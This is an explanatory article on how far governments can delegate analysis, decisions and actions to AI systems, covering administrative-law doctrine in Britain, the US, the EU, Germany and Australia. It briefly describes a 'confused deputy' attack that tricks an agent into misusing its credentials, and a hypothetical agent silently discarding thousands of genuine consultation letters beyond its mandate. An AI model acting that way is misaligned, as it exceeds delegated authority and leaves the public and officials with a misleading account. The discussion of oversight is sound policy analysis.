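# Limits on the authority given to AI systems in government and policy analysis

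## What it means to give an AI system authority in government

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort letters from the public, search records, forecast spending and draft documents, and in a few places software now renews licences or issues certificates without an official handling the case. Limits on the authority of these systems are the legal and technical rules that determine what a system may do for a public body and who is responsible for the result. Most of the ideas behind these rules are older than AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the American version of the problem to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways and then had to work out how non-experts could oversee it.

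To delegate is to give someone a power while staying answerable for how they use it. For example, if a minister lets a civil servant award small grants and the grants go to the wrong people, parliament questions the minister. The *principal* is the person or body the delegate works for, such as a minister, an agency or a legislature. *Delegated authority* is the power to analyse, decide or act that the delegate holds on the principal's behalf.

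Researchers have recently tried to apply this arrangement to *AI agents*, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each step. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls an agent delegated when a mandate is in force, meaning that the principal has transferred a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, and keeps whatever authority the mandate records. In government, a *mandate* is the written statement of what a system may do, for what purpose, with which data and until when. The paper classes an agent without a mandate as autonomous. By that definition, an agency that connects an agent to its files without settling the agent's powers has an autonomous agent, even if the purchase contract calls it something else.

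A mandate should give an AI system *bounded agency*, the ability to choose steps towards a goal within limits that someone else sets and can change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, states that the agent operates within the policy and does not write it. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent also cannot pass on more authority than it has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* expresses this condition in set notation, as a requirement that the behaviours open to the receiving agent form a subset of those delegated to the first.

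Research in this field also relies on the distinction between *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. Caputo repeats an admission that Justice John Paul Stevens made while the US Supreme Court deliberated over *Chevron*, a case full of technical argument about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The justices had formal authority, but the agency had real authority on the technical points.

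### Permission, access and influence

What an AI system "can" do in a ministry may refer to its permission, its access or its influence. Permission is what the mandate allows. Access is what the software lets the system do, including which accounts it can log into and which files it can open or change. Influence is how much its output affects officials' decisions. A decorator with a contract to paint one office and a key to the whole building has permission for one room and access to all of them. If the director asks his opinion of the floor plan and follows it, he also has influence that could not be inferred from the contract or the key.

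Limiting the resources an AI agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to express delegation in access-control software. But access can go beyond what an agency means to permit. For example, a login that lets a system read a mailbox may also let it reply. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends limits on operations as well as on tools, such as permission to read certain rows of a table but not change any. It also describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials. Public bodies should worry about this more than most, because so much of what they process is text from strangers.

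Governments also don't yet have a good way to check whether an action is permitted at the moment it happens. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing public infrastructure as strong at confirming who approved an action, but rated the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built". She was discussing agents that act for citizens and companies. A ministry running its own agent has an easier problem because it writes both the mandate and the access rules, but it still has to make the two match.

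Access rules do not limit a system's influence. A system allowed only to read and summarise can still determine a policy if people read nothing but its summary. People also tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, suspect that the language models behind chatbots make this worse, because the models' explanations can sound authoritative without reflecting the basis of the output.

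### Analysing, recommending, deciding and acting

The kind of work matters too. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes two examples. Britain's Parlex *analyses*. It searches the parliamentary record for what members have said on a subject, so that officials can take it into account while a policy is still in draft. Brazil's Alice comes closer to *recommending*. It scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error or waste, and in 2023 it checked nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits. "Recommending" seems the right word because the outcome of an audit is still open when it starts.

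Australia's automated Robodebt scheme is an example of *deciding*. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recount in *Beware of Government by AI* that it pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion between 2015 and 2019. The scheme sent people debts by post, with no official in between who could treat its output as a suggestion. A Royal Commission later found it "neither fair nor legal". For *acting*, Biometric Update gives the example of Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov, which renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its government services within two years.

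Deciding and acting are often separate. An AI system may decide that a licence should lapse while a clerk cancels it, or it may send ten thousand letters to carry out a decision a minister made alone. *Accountable partial understanding* distinguishes recommending from acting in a security example, where a system that recommends a firewall change needs different authority from one that deploys it.

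### Where a person can step in

How an AI system works affects whether anyone can catch its mistakes. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems that governments call "AI" into five types, based on technical differences that change what citizens, officials or auditors can do.

| Type | Where its rules come from | Example in Rystrøm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write them | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefits eligibility |
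| Glass-box | The system learns them from data, and experts can read them | Allegheny County's child-welfare score, from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | The system learns them from data, and even experts cannot meaningfully read them | Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool (a private-sector case) |
| General-purpose | An outside supplier trains a broad model, which the agency adapts | New York City's MyCity chatbot for businesses |
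| Agentic | A general-purpose model runs in a loop, with tools | Estonia's Bürokratt, still under development |

Evidence about one type of AI system often does not apply to another, and scholars often overlook this. Of 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration, 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

For delegation, the important distinction is between general-purpose and agentic systems. A chatbot takes an input and returns an output, which an official can compare with the source before deciding whether to use it. Until she uses it, the output changes nothing outside the conversation. This is the simplest form of *human review*, in which a person examines the output and can change or refuse it before it takes effect. Being able to read the output helps only if someone who knows the law reads it in time. Everyone could read what MyCity produced,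 and it still told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

With an agent, the person sets the goal and the boundaries and leaves the steps to the system. *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, distinguishes a chatbot, which can explain how to update a database, from an agent, which can update it if given access and permissions. An official might ask an agent for a report on a public consultation. The agent might open the inbox, discard what it classes as duplicates, draw up categories, file each letter under one of them, query a database and write the text. If it discarded two thousand genuine letters because they shared a campaign group's wording, the finished report would still read well. Reviewing the report would come too late, so the official would have needed to forbid deletion beforehand or check the discarded letters during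 the run. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore expect oversight of agents to move from judging outputs afterwards to monitoring the system, and intervening, while it runs.

According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* grades an AI system's authority on four levels by what the human has to do. At the lowest level, the system makes a recommendation and a person alone decides whether to act. At the second, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it proceeds unless a person stops it, so an inattentive supervisor in effect approves the action. At the highest, it acts with no human involvement.

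### How much governments have handed over so far

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where federal agencies report their AI uses each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, and agencies class 445 of them (12.3%) as "high-impact". Caputo takes both figures from the 13 April 2026 version of OMB's inventory, and they match press reports.

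The growth rate is less certain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses, across 56 agencies. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports a 69% increase across 41 agencies. The two agree on the 2025 total, so they must use different totals for 2024 (Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130). Some of the growth also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had begun listing research projects it used to leave out.

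The total both overcounts and undercounts delegated authority. It includes plans, pilots and retired systems; Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies have deployed or piloted. It omits the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most everyday office AI, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify ordinary commercial products in bulk unless a use is high-impact. This last omission is large, since an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

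The figure of 445 needs even more caution because it depends on a judgement about influence. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. Under the 2025 test, the output must be "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis. Another 110 uses fall into a new category for systems presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that "principal basis" can be very hard to judge when a system informs a person, and that it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making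 process. She seems right, because a tool can strongly influence a decision without being its main basis, and the figure of 445 excludes such tools.

Sorting public comments illustrates the difficulty. US agencies must take public comments on most new rules. According to Caputo, a recent revision of one air-quality standard drew 700,000 comments and took three years. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses an agentic system to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Neither tool decides what the rule will be, but officials who rely on the results are relying on an AI system's reading of public opinion.

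Elsewhere, only a minority of governments use AI for policy work so far. In the OECD's survey, 31 of 36 member countries used AI for internal processes, but only 13 used it to support policymaking. The United States and Germany did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were much of a practical concern for ministries.

On 25 September 2026, a group of government officials introduced the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, which sits under the organisation's working party of senior digital officials. According to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the group's task is to find out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. The OECD uses *agentic AI* to mean several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with little supervision. The members come from different legal traditions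 and do not expect one answer, but they agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep these systems safe and trustworthy.

### Why delegation is risky

People delegate because they lack the time or knowledge to do a job themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check the result. Scholars of administration divide the danger into "information asymmetry", where the delegate has information that the principal (the person delegating) lacks, and "preference divergence", where the delegate pursues different goals from the principal's. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) applies both terms from administrative law to AI.

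Delegation becomes hard to manage when the principal cannot see all of the delegate's work and the delegate's aims also differ from hers. A principal who sees everything will notice when the delegate departs from her aims, and even one who sees nothing comes to little harm if the delegate wants exactly what she wants. An official who has read fifty letters out of many thousands cannot tell from an AI system's summary whether it left out a rare but serious objection. The system might do so simply because it was instructed to keep the list of themes short.

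An AI system's preferences can diverge from the government's without hostility or malfunction. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as risk factors, and wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families. The government wanted to find fraudsters, but the system selected for something else. Better technology does not necessarily fix this problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* measures the principal's loss against the agent's mandate, and warns against treating that loss as a failure of capability, because a highly capable agent can still do what nobody authorised.

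In a hypothetical case, a housing ministry has run a public consultation and received 40,000 responses. It wants an AI system to sort the responses, compare the options for a housing subsidy, draft a recommendation and publish the result. It has not asked the system to choose the subsidy. To do these tasks, the system would need to read the public's responses, work with the ministry's figures, and have a login that lets it publish on the ministry's website.

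## What the law lets officials hand to a machine

Public officials have only the powers that the law gives them, so a ministry that wants to hand a task to an AI system has to find out whether the responsible official may pass it on. Britain, the United States and other common-law countries start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further without authority. An English court applied the maxim in *Allingham v Minister of Agriculture* (1948). Regulations let a county committee tell farmers what to grow and where. The committee ordered a farmer to grow sugar beet but left its executive officer to choose the field, and the court held the order invalid because that choice belonged to the committee. The order would probably have stood if the committee had chosen the field itself on the officer's advice.

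An AI system that sorts, drafts and files makes many choices of about this size. Its login doesn't show whether it is allowed to make them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards cannot establish whether anyone validly granted an agent its legal authority, or who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a legal registry for AI agents, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the point holds with or without a registry.

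### Ministers, civil servants and software

Statutes give British ministers far more decisions than they could ever make in person, so government could not function if courts applied the maxim strictly to them. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The owners of a food factory challenged its wartime requisition, arguing that a civil servant had signed the notice and that the people who legally held the power had never considered the case. The court upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that officials exercise a minister's functions in the minister's name, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

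Under the *Carltona* doctrine, an official who exercises a minister's power acts as the minister's "alter ego", as Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*, an essay on the doctrine. The decision is constitutionally the minister's own, so strictly speaking the power has not been delegated. Someone who does delegate a power must keep close enough control for the decision to remain identifiably theirs. That requirement does not apply under *Carltona*, because the doctrine treats the minister and the official as one.

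English courts have not settled whether the *Carltona* principle can cover software. Lord Greene's practical reason for the principle has become stronger as the number of decisions has grown, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer's output just as for a clerk's. But *Carltona* lets an official's judgement count as the minister's, which presupposes someone who can exercise judgement. A civil servant can refuse an unlawful instruction, notice that a case is odd, and explain herself to a committee of MPs. Illingworth expects problems both when algorithms make decisions in a minister's name and when they only assist.

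Most legal writers lean towards the view that public law does not easily accommodate automated decisions. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes in the lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that English public law developed around individual human administrators and without a concept of the state as a legal actor. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law by default places responsibility for a statutory power on a human being, and that lawyers should be sceptical of claims that such powers can be automated. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, concludes that the British rule against delegation "faces serious challenges" in accommodating automated decisions, even though it has become permissive since the 1940s and now allows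 a great deal of delegation within public administration.

Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt by statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided a departmental officer is responsible for operating it. Australia's social security and migration statutes contain similar powers. These provisions suggest that legislators did not think the general law was enough, although legislatures also pass laws to be safe. A department that wants software to replace the official should look for a provision of this kind. If the software only helps an official who still makes the decision, the department does not need *Carltona* to cover the software.

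Even a human official cannot always decide for the minister. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the court read the legislation as requiring the Secretary of State to consider the case personally. The Court of Appeal held in *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005) that a minister who decides personally must know enough to make an informed judgement, and that *Carltona* does not let facts known only to civil servants count as the minister's knowledge. The minister may rely on a summary, but one that leaves out something essential can make the decision unlawful. A summary written by an AI system should meet the same standard.

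### American limits on delegation

In the United States, Congress can delegate power to an agency, which can then delegate it to someone else. Different rules govern the two steps.

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about tariffs, and courts have rarely found the principle missing. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a reference work on the Constitution, the Supreme Court has struck down only two grants of power to public bodies on this ground, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of surplus oil without guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. Courts have since accepted standards as loose as "public interest" and "just and reasonable."

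The U.S. Supreme Court kept to this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money for the fund but had not set a maximum. Six justices held that "sufficient" set both a floor and a ceiling, because the statute also defined who should benefit and what kinds of service the money could support. In general, they said, Congress must make clear the policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

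This test applies to Congress, so it does not determine what an agency may hand to software. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* uses it as an analogy, suggesting that people should also delegate to AI systems only for specific, limited purposes, and calls its own analysis preliminary. The analogy is useful for drafting instructions to an AI system. "Find the best housing policy" resembles the 1935 industry codes, whereas "compare these three subsidies by cost and by number of households helped" sets a policy and limits the task. The Supreme Court has also refused to let an agency cure an unlimited grant of power by adopting its own limits. By the same reasoning, an AI system's self-imposed restrictions cannot replace a mandate from the people delegating to it.

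#### Passing power to outsiders

Courts are stricter about delegating power to people outside government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry, because it gave public power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they governed. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court approved a revised law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could accept, reject or change them.

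The fullest account of what an agency may delegate comes from *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established phone companies must share with new competitors, after considering whether the competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC left much of that decision to state regulators. Stephenson (2023), who was a law clerk at the time, recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the earlier case law seemed a confusing mess, and he credits the opinion with bringing order to it.

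The court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise, but may not delegate them to outsiders unless Congress affirmatively allows it. An agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide. When an outsider decides, it is less clear who is accountable, and the outsider may pursue different goals, a danger the court called "policy drift". The court applied the same rule to state governments, which were the outsiders in this case.

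Outsiders may still contribute in three ways. An agency may make its permission depend on a relevant decision by someone else, as when the managers of a national seashore required drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. It may also have outsiders gather facts or give advice. The judges rejected the FCC's claim that the states were only finding facts, because the states had almost unlimited discretion to define the markets they were assessing and the FCC's review of their work was "neither timely nor assured". The court also warned agencies against "rubber-stamping" other people's decisions and calling them advice.

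In *Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the role of a private non-profit company that helps the FCC run the subsidy fund. Each quarter the company adds up the phone companies' revenue forecasts and estimates what the programmes will cost. The FCC reviews the figures, changes them if necessary, and uses them to set the percentage of revenue that each phone company must pay, which was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022. The challengers argued that the FCC approved the figures automatically. The Court said it did not matter how often the FCC changed them, because they could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

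That rule gives a ministry a lot of room to use an AI adviser, because it protects the agency's formal authority but requires little inquiry into who has real authority. Officials should still be cautious about relying on it. The company in the case works under detailed FCC rules, "may not make policy", and must go to the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. (In AI oversight, this last duty is called *escalation*, which means passing a case to a person because it lies at or beyond the limits of the mandate.) Adding up revenue forecasts also leaves far less room for judgement than deciding which of 40,000 people's objections belong together. And the justices were applying the Constitution's limit on private power, whereas the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a statute to determine whom Congress had chosen to decide. The D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber stamps still applies to questions about whom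 a statute authorizes to decide.

#### Is software an outsider?

Courts developed these rules for people and organisations, not AI systems. An article from Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that machine learning is "just like any other machine", and that responsible officials may use it under existing American law as they have long used scales and measuring instruments. This is convincing for a model that predicts rainfall, but less so for one that summarises public opinion, because that model selects which themes to report, whereas a scale measures weight in a predefined unit. The article also predates the chatbots that ministries now use.

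Two more American rules depend less on whether software counts as an outsider. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their charges without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." He meant that the person who decided had to consider the evidence, though an examiner could collect it and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it. Strictly, *Morgan* covers decisions for which a statute requires a hearing. For most general regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act separately requires agencies to consider the relevant comments they receive.

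The *Morgan* duty is hard to enforce because in 1941, in the same dispute, the Court said that judges should not question an official about his mental processes. An AI system might make a breach easier to detect, because its *log*, the stored record of what it read, produced and did, could show that it received 40,000 letters and that no official opened any of them.

The last rule, from procurement, bars US agencies from hiring contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as functions so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office lists determining agency policy as one of these functions. Under the letter, contractors may draft policy documents and analyse options, but this work is close enough to inherently governmental that agencies must supervise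 it with special care. The rule plainly applies to a consultancy that uses AI to write a department's policy. Nobody drafted it with software in mind, though, and it is unclear how it applies to a tool that federal employees run themselves. Read literally, the requirement that employees perform these functions rules out machines as well as contractors.

| American rule | Whom it restrains | How it bears on an AI system |
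|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Congress, when it empowers an agency | By analogy, as a model for writing a mandate |
| Ban on private lawmaking | Congress and agencies, when they empower private parties | Directly if a supplier makes the decision; otherwise by analogy |
| Subdelegation | Agencies, when they pass on a power from Congress | By analogy for the agency's own software; probably directly if an outside company runs it and its output settles the matter |
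| *Morgan* | Officials who decide after a hearing | Directly, because officials must consider the evidence whatever tools they use |
| Inherently governmental functions | Agencies that buy services | Directly for contractors; unclear for software that employees run |

It is hard to predict how American judges will fill the gaps in the law. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings as an effort to move authority to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible. One of those rulings, *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the President in June 2026. If he is right, judges with that concern are unlikely to welcome a decision that no official will take responsibility for.

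### Laws on automated decisions

Some countries have rules specifically for automated decisions, which apply directly to AI. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

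In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a government agency to get around the word "solely" by having an official sign whatever the computer produces. SCHUFA, a German credit company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

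*SCHUFA* and *Consumers' Research* point in opposite directions. The American justices asked whether the adviser's figures could take effect without the agency, and did not care how freely the agency agreed. The European judges asked how much the score influenced the outcome. An official who approves nearly every recommendation would probably be safe under the American test and might well not be under the European one. (The comparison is loose, since one case was about the structure of government and the other about personal data.)

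A European authority that wants to automate decisions about people will usually need the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions authorised by law. *Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) describes two ways to keep such a system within constitutional principles. The legislature can set out in some detail beforehand how the system must decide, or people can review its output, and a country may use both. Galetta and Hofmann add that giving detailed reasons for decisions is central to compliance, and that authorities must adapt the programming to the principles of good administration, whether they wrote the software or bought it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful.

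Britain inherited Article 22 but loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. As Sales explains, the general prohibition now covers only sensitive categories of data, such as medical records. For other personal data, a public body may automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision now counts as solely automated when no human has been meaningfully involved, so signing it off without real review should not exempt it from these rules. British courts have yet to interpret the new articles, and Sales warns that they may have few chances, because most data protection complaints go first to a regulator and then to a tribunal that cannot set binding precedents.

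Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A computer may therefore apply a fixed formula where the law allows it, but may not decide under this section whether a family's hardship deserves an exception. Tax and social security have their own, somewhat more permissive rules.

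Australia's leading case shows what can happen when the law recognises only human decisions. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to say he would owe no further interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid. The office then said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never decided to waive the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the office, holding that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and that no official had gone through one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change to reflect how agencies now work.

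The majority's view protects the principle that humans hold public power, but it left the man who trusted the letter worse off. As Blycha and colleagues note, a Canadian tribunal took the opposite approach in a 2024 case against a private company, rejecting Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Citizens would be better off if governments had to follow the Canadian approach, but public law makes this difficult because an agency generally cannot bind itself to do something it has no power to do.

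Australia is still developing a general legal framework for automated government decisions. After the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended reform in 2023, the government accepted the need for a consistent framework, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

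### Why policy analysis often escapes these laws

If an AI system wrongly refuses a tenant in the EU a housing subsidy, the tenant can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. If the system instead misreads several thousand consultation letters, a minister relying on its summary might design a subsidy that leaves out everyone in shared housing. Far more people would lose money, but Article 22 would probably give none of them a claim about the summary, because the summary was not a decision about any of them.

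Most of the laws above apply only to decisions about particular people or cases. The British safeguards protect people when a system uses their data to make a decision about them. Section 35a covers administrative acts, which in German law settle particular cases, so it does not cover a ministry's analysis of subsidy options. Data protection law applies to the names, addresses and health details in the letters, so the ministry needs a lawful reason to process them and must keep them secure, but the law does not require the summary to be fair. Sales also points out that data protection law gives no remedy to companies or charities whose data a government uses. Such organisations often write the longest consultation responses.

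The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they make decisions about individuals. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists most of the uses that qualify. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and essential services, but it does not include advising a minister on what the law should be. The systems it does cover include those that help public authorities judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, those intended to influence how people vote, and those that help judges research and apply the law.

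Some policy work could still fall under Annex III, for example if the same tool also assessed individual applicants. Even then, unless the system profiles people, its supplier can argue that it poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028. The delay changes little for a ministry that analyses policy options, since the high-risk duties would mostly not have applied to that work anyway.

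Older, more general rules still apply when a public body uses an AI system to read consultation responses, because they don't depend on how the responses are read. In Britain, a public body that consults must do so fairly. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), a case about council tax, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the usual requirements for this, including that the body conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The American duty to consider comments is similar.

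The British duty to consider equality also covers general policies. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, which Sales describes, a campaigner challenged a police force's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the duty because it had not satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. The lack of evidence of bias when the trial began was no defence. A ministry that uses AI to sort the public's views should likewise expect to be asked whether the system handles letters in poor English, or from a particular community, as well as the rest.

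These general duties offer limited protection. They govern what officials must consider but set no technical standard for the system, and somebody has to discover a problem and bring a case to enforce them. A person whose letter the system filed under the wrong heading will probably never find out, whereas a tenant who receives a refusal at least knows that there was a decision.

### The ministry's four tasks

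In most of these countries, the answers for the invented housing ministry's four tasks would be broadly similar.

The ministry may use the AI system to sort the 40,000 responses. Sorting exercises no statutory power, and it resembles the compiling of information that the D.C. Circuit was willing to accept even from outsiders. But if the system sets some responses aside as duplicates and nobody checks, the ministry may have failed to consider responses it had a duty to consider. An official does not have to read every response, but someone must be able to show that the summary gave the person who decides the substance of the responses.

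*Comparing the subsidy options* is also lawful as advice. But if the AI system chooses to rank them by cost per household rather than by how many people they keep from losing their homes, it has made part of the policy choice. A similar problem arose with the American state regulators, whose supposed fact-finding turned out to include defining the market. The ministry can avoid this by setting the criteria itself before the comparison starts.

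The system may also draft the recommendation, so long as the minister can reject it and knows enough to do so. Before it does, the ministry's lawyers should check whether the housing statute requires the minister to decide personally, as in *Adams*. They should also make sure that the minister's briefing includes the strongest objections, since under the *Health Stores* ruling a fact that stays in the department's files, or in the AI system's, does not count as known to the minister.

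*Publishing the result* needs the most care because it is the only one of the four tasks that takes effect outside the ministry. If the minister has approved the exact text, posting it is clerical work that software may do. If the system can publish text that no authorised person has approved, it is making statements on the government's behalf, and neither *Carltona* nor the American cases on advice offer a secure basis for that. *Pintarich* shows that a mistake may harm the people who rely on it. A landlord or tenant who relied on the announcement could find that, legally, the ministry had never decided anything.

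Letting the system publish unless an official objects within, say, two weeks would not be much safer. Under the FCC's rules, its figure is "deemed approved" after 14 days, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this, but only because the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the figure before the 14 days began. In the EU, if the text informed the public on a matter of public interest, the ministry would also have to disclose that AI had generated it, unless a person had reviewed the text and someone held editorial responsibility for it.

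If the ministry later used the same system to decide which households receive the subsidy, Article 22 would apply in the EU, as would the Annex III duties once they take effect. A German ministry would also need a legal provision that allows full automation, and under section 35a it could not automate any case that called for discretion.

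## Which decisions should stay with people

A ministry may be legally allowed to give a task to an AI system and still have good reasons to leave it to staff. The law on delegation mostly concerns who makes the final decision, and an official can formally make that decision while approving everything the system produces. Arguments for keeping such decisions with people usually appeal to competence (people would decide better), responsibility (somebody must answer for the result) or legitimacy (those who live with a decision should have some control over whoever makes it). Better technology could defeat the argument from competence but would weaken the other two much less.

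### The case for delegating more

Human officials are inconsistent, slow and biased, and a government that refuses a better tool also harms people. Some of the best-known evidence is about bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City arrest records to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In their simulations, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study estimated this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. If the estimate is roughly right, leaving bail to unaided judges means jailing many people for no gain in safety.

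*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that algorithms are also often, though not always, more explainable than people, and that an agency may be able to fix a fault in an algorithm that it could not fix in a person. Delay matters too, because a family that waits eight months for a careful human decision on its housing subsidy may lose its home in the meantime.

The main problem with this argument is scale. As Ramos and Stojmenova Duh observe, a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, whereas an AI agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. When Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care people needed, some people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis suddenly lost 20–50% of their care. Courts eventually halted both systems. Nobody, including its creators, could fully explain how the Arkansas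 system worked, so it lacked the advantage of being easy to correct. This doesn't prove that the nurses were more accurate on average, but it suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide when the errors all happen at once and affect people who can't easily fight them.

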